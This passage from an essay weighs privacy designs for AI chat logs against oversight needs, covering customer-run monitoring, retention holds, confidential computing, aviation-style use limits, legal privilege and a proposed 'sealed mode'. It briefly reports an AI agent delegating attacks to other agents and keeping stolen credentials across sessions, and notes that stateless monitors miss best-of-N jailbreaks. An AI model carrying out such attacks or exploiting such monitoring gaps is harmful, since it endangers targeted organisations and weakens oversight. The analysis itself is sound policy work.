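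Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system entered public beta in November. The alerts contain no prompts or responses, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. The monitoring still works across sessions, which matters for attacks like one Anthropic reported in September. In that case, an agent delegated attacks on about 50 organisations to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

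Besides secrecy, this design gives a bank or hospital alert reviewers who understand the business and may already have permission to see patients' records or legally privileged documents. But the customer must find staff to do the reviewing, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A small firm may enable the system and leave the alerts unread. The design also does little to restrain an employer that wants to rank its staff, because it gives the employer the logs.

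OpenAI's Private Safety Processing divides control in much the same way. OpenAI has also been developing an option in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. This would let businesses that can't run their own storage use Private Safety Processing too.

Outsiders have had little chance to check either system. When OpenAI previewed its version in August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* observed that nobody outside the company could verify its central claim, that the system detects patterns across chats without any employee reading them. OpenAI's documentation now cites a technical white paper, but that is the company's own description of its design, not an independent test. Neither company's announcement gives the share of misuse its monitoring catches, so we can't tell how much more they would detect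 with their own reviewers.

These systems are also designed for organisations. Someone who uses a personal ChatGPT account to ask about a lump has no security team to receive alerts, and few people could manage their own encryption keys. An independent body could perhaps hold keys for consumers and release a conversation only when a reviewer gave a reason, but it would become an attractive target for hackers and governments.

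### Logging access and limiting retention

Companies can make snooping riskier by recording every time someone opens a log. Anthropic offers eligible organisations an audit log of access to their data and lets them manage their own encryption keys. An access log deters a curious employee only if someone impartial checks it. Users have the most reason to check, but they usually can't see the log. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, recommends that companies notify users, where feasible, when a chat goes to human review, or let them see an audit log.

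Users could then find out whether anyone has read a particular chat. Deployers would sometimes have to delay the notice, since telling a user who is planning an attack that a reviewer has read the plan could help them evade the police. But deployers could wait a few months in dangerous cases and still give prompt notice in the rest, including most of the chats in Project Lily.

Keeping logs only briefly limits the harm from later events such as hacking, a court order, a bankruptcy sale or a new manager's decision to use the data differently. When an organisation learns of an incident, it can keep important evidence by placing a hold on the relevant records, which stops their deletion. The hold should cover as few people as possible and have an end date. A broad hold can seriously harm privacy, as it did when a court order made OpenAI preserve millions of uninvolved people's chats.

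A hold preserves evidence only if someone notices the problem before the logs are deleted. Anthropic discovered the January break-in after about seven months. If it had deleted those transcripts after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone by March, and even the AI Act's six-month minimum would have been slightly too short. An organisation could reduce this problem by deleting the content of most chats after 30 days but keeping a smaller record, such as tool calls and error codes, for a year. That record would have shown that Claude had connected to outside systems, though not why.

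Jenkins and colleagues propose research on layered records of this kind, with separate retention rules for routine data and for evidence that regulators need. They also suggest a good test for any design, which is whether courts, regulators and affected users can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. They have not yet applied this test to a design.

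### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware to stop even the company running an AI system from reading what the system processes. The chip encrypts part of its memory so that other software on the machine and the machine's administrators can't read it. Before sending a chat, the user's device checks which program is running in the protected memory, a step called remote attestation. The chip signs a hash of the program, and the device compares it with the hash of the version that the company has published or that outside experts have inspected. If the hashes match, the device sends the chat in a form that only the protected program can decrypt.

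The same method can protect the company's model from theft. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the hardware decrypts the model only after both sides have passed these checks. The protection must cover the graphics processors that do most of the computation, as well as the main processor.

Large companies already use versions of this for consumers. Christakis describes Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Apple's Private Cloud Compute, whose servers are built so that they can't retain a user's data after answering. According to the LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, Google has announced a similar service, and a subpoena can't make a company hand over chats it can't read. The police could still take them from the user's device, as the FBI took Heppner's.

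Automated misuse detection can continue, because a classifier can run inside the protected memory and send out only an alert. The alert can reveal very little. With ten categories and four severity levels, for example, there are only 40 possible alerts. But users would need to know what the classifiers look for, because a company could add one that detects political dissent just as easily as one that detects malware. Attestation helps if someone competent inspects each new version of the program.

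If the system deletes everything after each answer, as Apple's does, it can't compare requests, so it would miss best-of-N jailbreaking and other attacks spread over many chats. A company could fix this by keeping encrypted records that only the protected program can open, but users would then have to trust that no later version of the program will release them.

Human review is harder to replace. In the earlier threat-detection example, fewer than one flag in a thousand identified a dangerous user before people read the chats. A company that couldn't read them would have to ignore most flags or act against large numbers of harmless users. It might reasonably refuse to answer a flagged question, since a mistaken refusal does limited harm, but it would have no good basis for calling the police.

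Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these techniques can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. A user appealing a ban would have to show the company the chat, which is easy for an innocent user unless the chat is about something humiliating to share, such as sex or illness. Anthropic needed the full transcript to run its experiments on Mythos 5 after an incident. A system could let users release transcripts to investigators, but a user who had caused an incident deliberately would refuse.

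### What aviation restricts

The designs so far limit who can see a log, but rules can also limit how it is used, as they do in American aviation. Many airlines download data from ordinary flights to look for risky patterns, such as landing approaches that are too fast. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the airline's programme, a federal regulation (14 CFR 13.401) bars the agency from using this data in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

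Airlines typically separate the data from pilots' names as well. A gatekeeper, often a representative of the pilots' union, is the only person who can link a flight to its crew, and may phone the captain to ask what happened. NASA runs a related scheme in which pilots report their own mistakes. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally can't use them to punish pilots unless they concern an accident or a crime.

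These rules let some careless pilots escape punishment in order to reveal mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden. It is hard to measure how much they improve safety, because airlines choose whether to take part and safety-conscious ones may be more likely to do so.

An employer could adopt the same rules for AI logs. Security staff could use the logs to find leaks and trace errors, but managers couldn't use them in appraisals or to choose whom to lay off, except in cases of deliberate misconduct. A promise alone might not change how people behave. Almog's freelancers took less of the AI's advice even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge only their future accuracy. A gatekeeper would probably be more convincing, because a manager who never receives the names can't break the promise.

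The comparison is weaker for chatbots. Pilots have a union that can bargain over the rules and object if an airline breaks them, while a chatbot's users have no representative. AI companies also need to identify and stop users who deliberately misuse the chatbot, whereas airlines rarely face deliberate misuse by pilots. An exception for deliberate acts would cover a malicious hacker, but the company would have to read the chats to decide whether an act was deliberate.

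### Legal privilege and "sealed mode"

A legal privilege for AI chats would let users keep them out of court, much as they can keep out conversations with a lawyer. It would have protected R.K.C.'s question about his father, and perhaps Heppner's notes on his defence. It would not affect what the AI company does with a chat, such as training on it or paying contractors to read it.

A privilege for AI chats would hurt people who need the chats as evidence. Adam Raine's parents rely partly on his messages in their case against OpenAI, and British Columbia wanted the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history. The privilege should therefore belong to the user or the user's heirs, so that a company can't invoke it to hide its product's failures. It would also need an exception for planning a crime, like the one in attorney-client privilege. Even with those limits, a defendant accused of harassment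 might be able to withhold chats that would prove the victim's account.

Christakis argues that companies can't credibly ask courts to stay out of these chats while using the same chats for training and advertising. Judge Rakoff's reasoning in *Heppner* supports this, since he relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy to find that the chats weren't confidential.

Christakis therefore proposes that chatbots offer a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects, starting with health. The company would not use sealed chats for advertising, or for training except in narrow safety cases defined in advance. The chatbot could remember a patient's history from one sealed chat to the next, but would keep it out of ordinary chats and let the patient delete it. The company would delete sealed chats quickly by default. Staff could read them only in exceptional cases that met set criteria. An unalterable log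 would record each time they did, and there would be periodic independent reviews.

Some evidence suggests that people want this. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey in which 45% of more than 2,000 American adults said chatbot companies should never store health information. Sealed Mode would also suit people better than existing temporary chats, which keep no memory of earlier conversations and so can't help someone manage a long illness.

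No company has tested the full proposal. Its main weakness may be that people don't always know in advance that a chat will become sensitive. Someone asking for low-sugar recipes might not mention a diagnosis until the tenth message. The chatbot could then offer to seal the whole conversation, but it would first have to detect that the subject was sensitive. Choosing the health lane also creates metadata that suggests the user has a health concern, even if nobody reads the chat.

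Sealing health chats would make it harder to discover that a chatbot was giving bad medical advice. Differentially private counts of topics and complaints could reveal some of these errors, and patients could volunteer transcripts when something went wrong. Christakis also wants independent verification, perhaps through certification, since users couldn't otherwise tell whether a chat labeled as sealed really was.

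### Comparing the designs

Several of these designs work better together. For example, an organisation could keep tamper-evident logs for 30 days, encrypted with a customer's keys, and publish differentially private totals.

| Design | Harms it addresses | Oversight it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate summaries, as in Clio's research runs | Analysts reading individual chats | Rare failures; checks against the original chats |
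| Differential privacy | Identifying people from published results, even with planted chats | Small counts and most detail |
| Trigger-based recording | Profiling from long histories | Slow failures and any that no trigger recognises |
| Tamper-evident logs | Altered or missing evidence | None, but false entries survive |
| Customer-held keys | The provider's staff reading or reusing chats | The provider's ability to investigate a dishonest customer |
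| Logged access | Secret snooping by staff | Little, if notices to dangerous users can wait |
| Short retention with holds | Later breaches, court orders, sales and secondary use | Failures that nobody notices before deletion |
| Confidential computing | Reading by the provider, or by anyone who can compel it | Human review; most reconstruction of incidents |
| Limits on use, as in aviation | Punishment or scoring based on safety records | Discipline for careless mistakes |
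| Legal privilege | Opponents using a person's chats in court | Evidence that other people need for their cases |
| Sealed mode | Training, advertising and routine human review of sensitive chats | Early signs of bad advice on those subjects |
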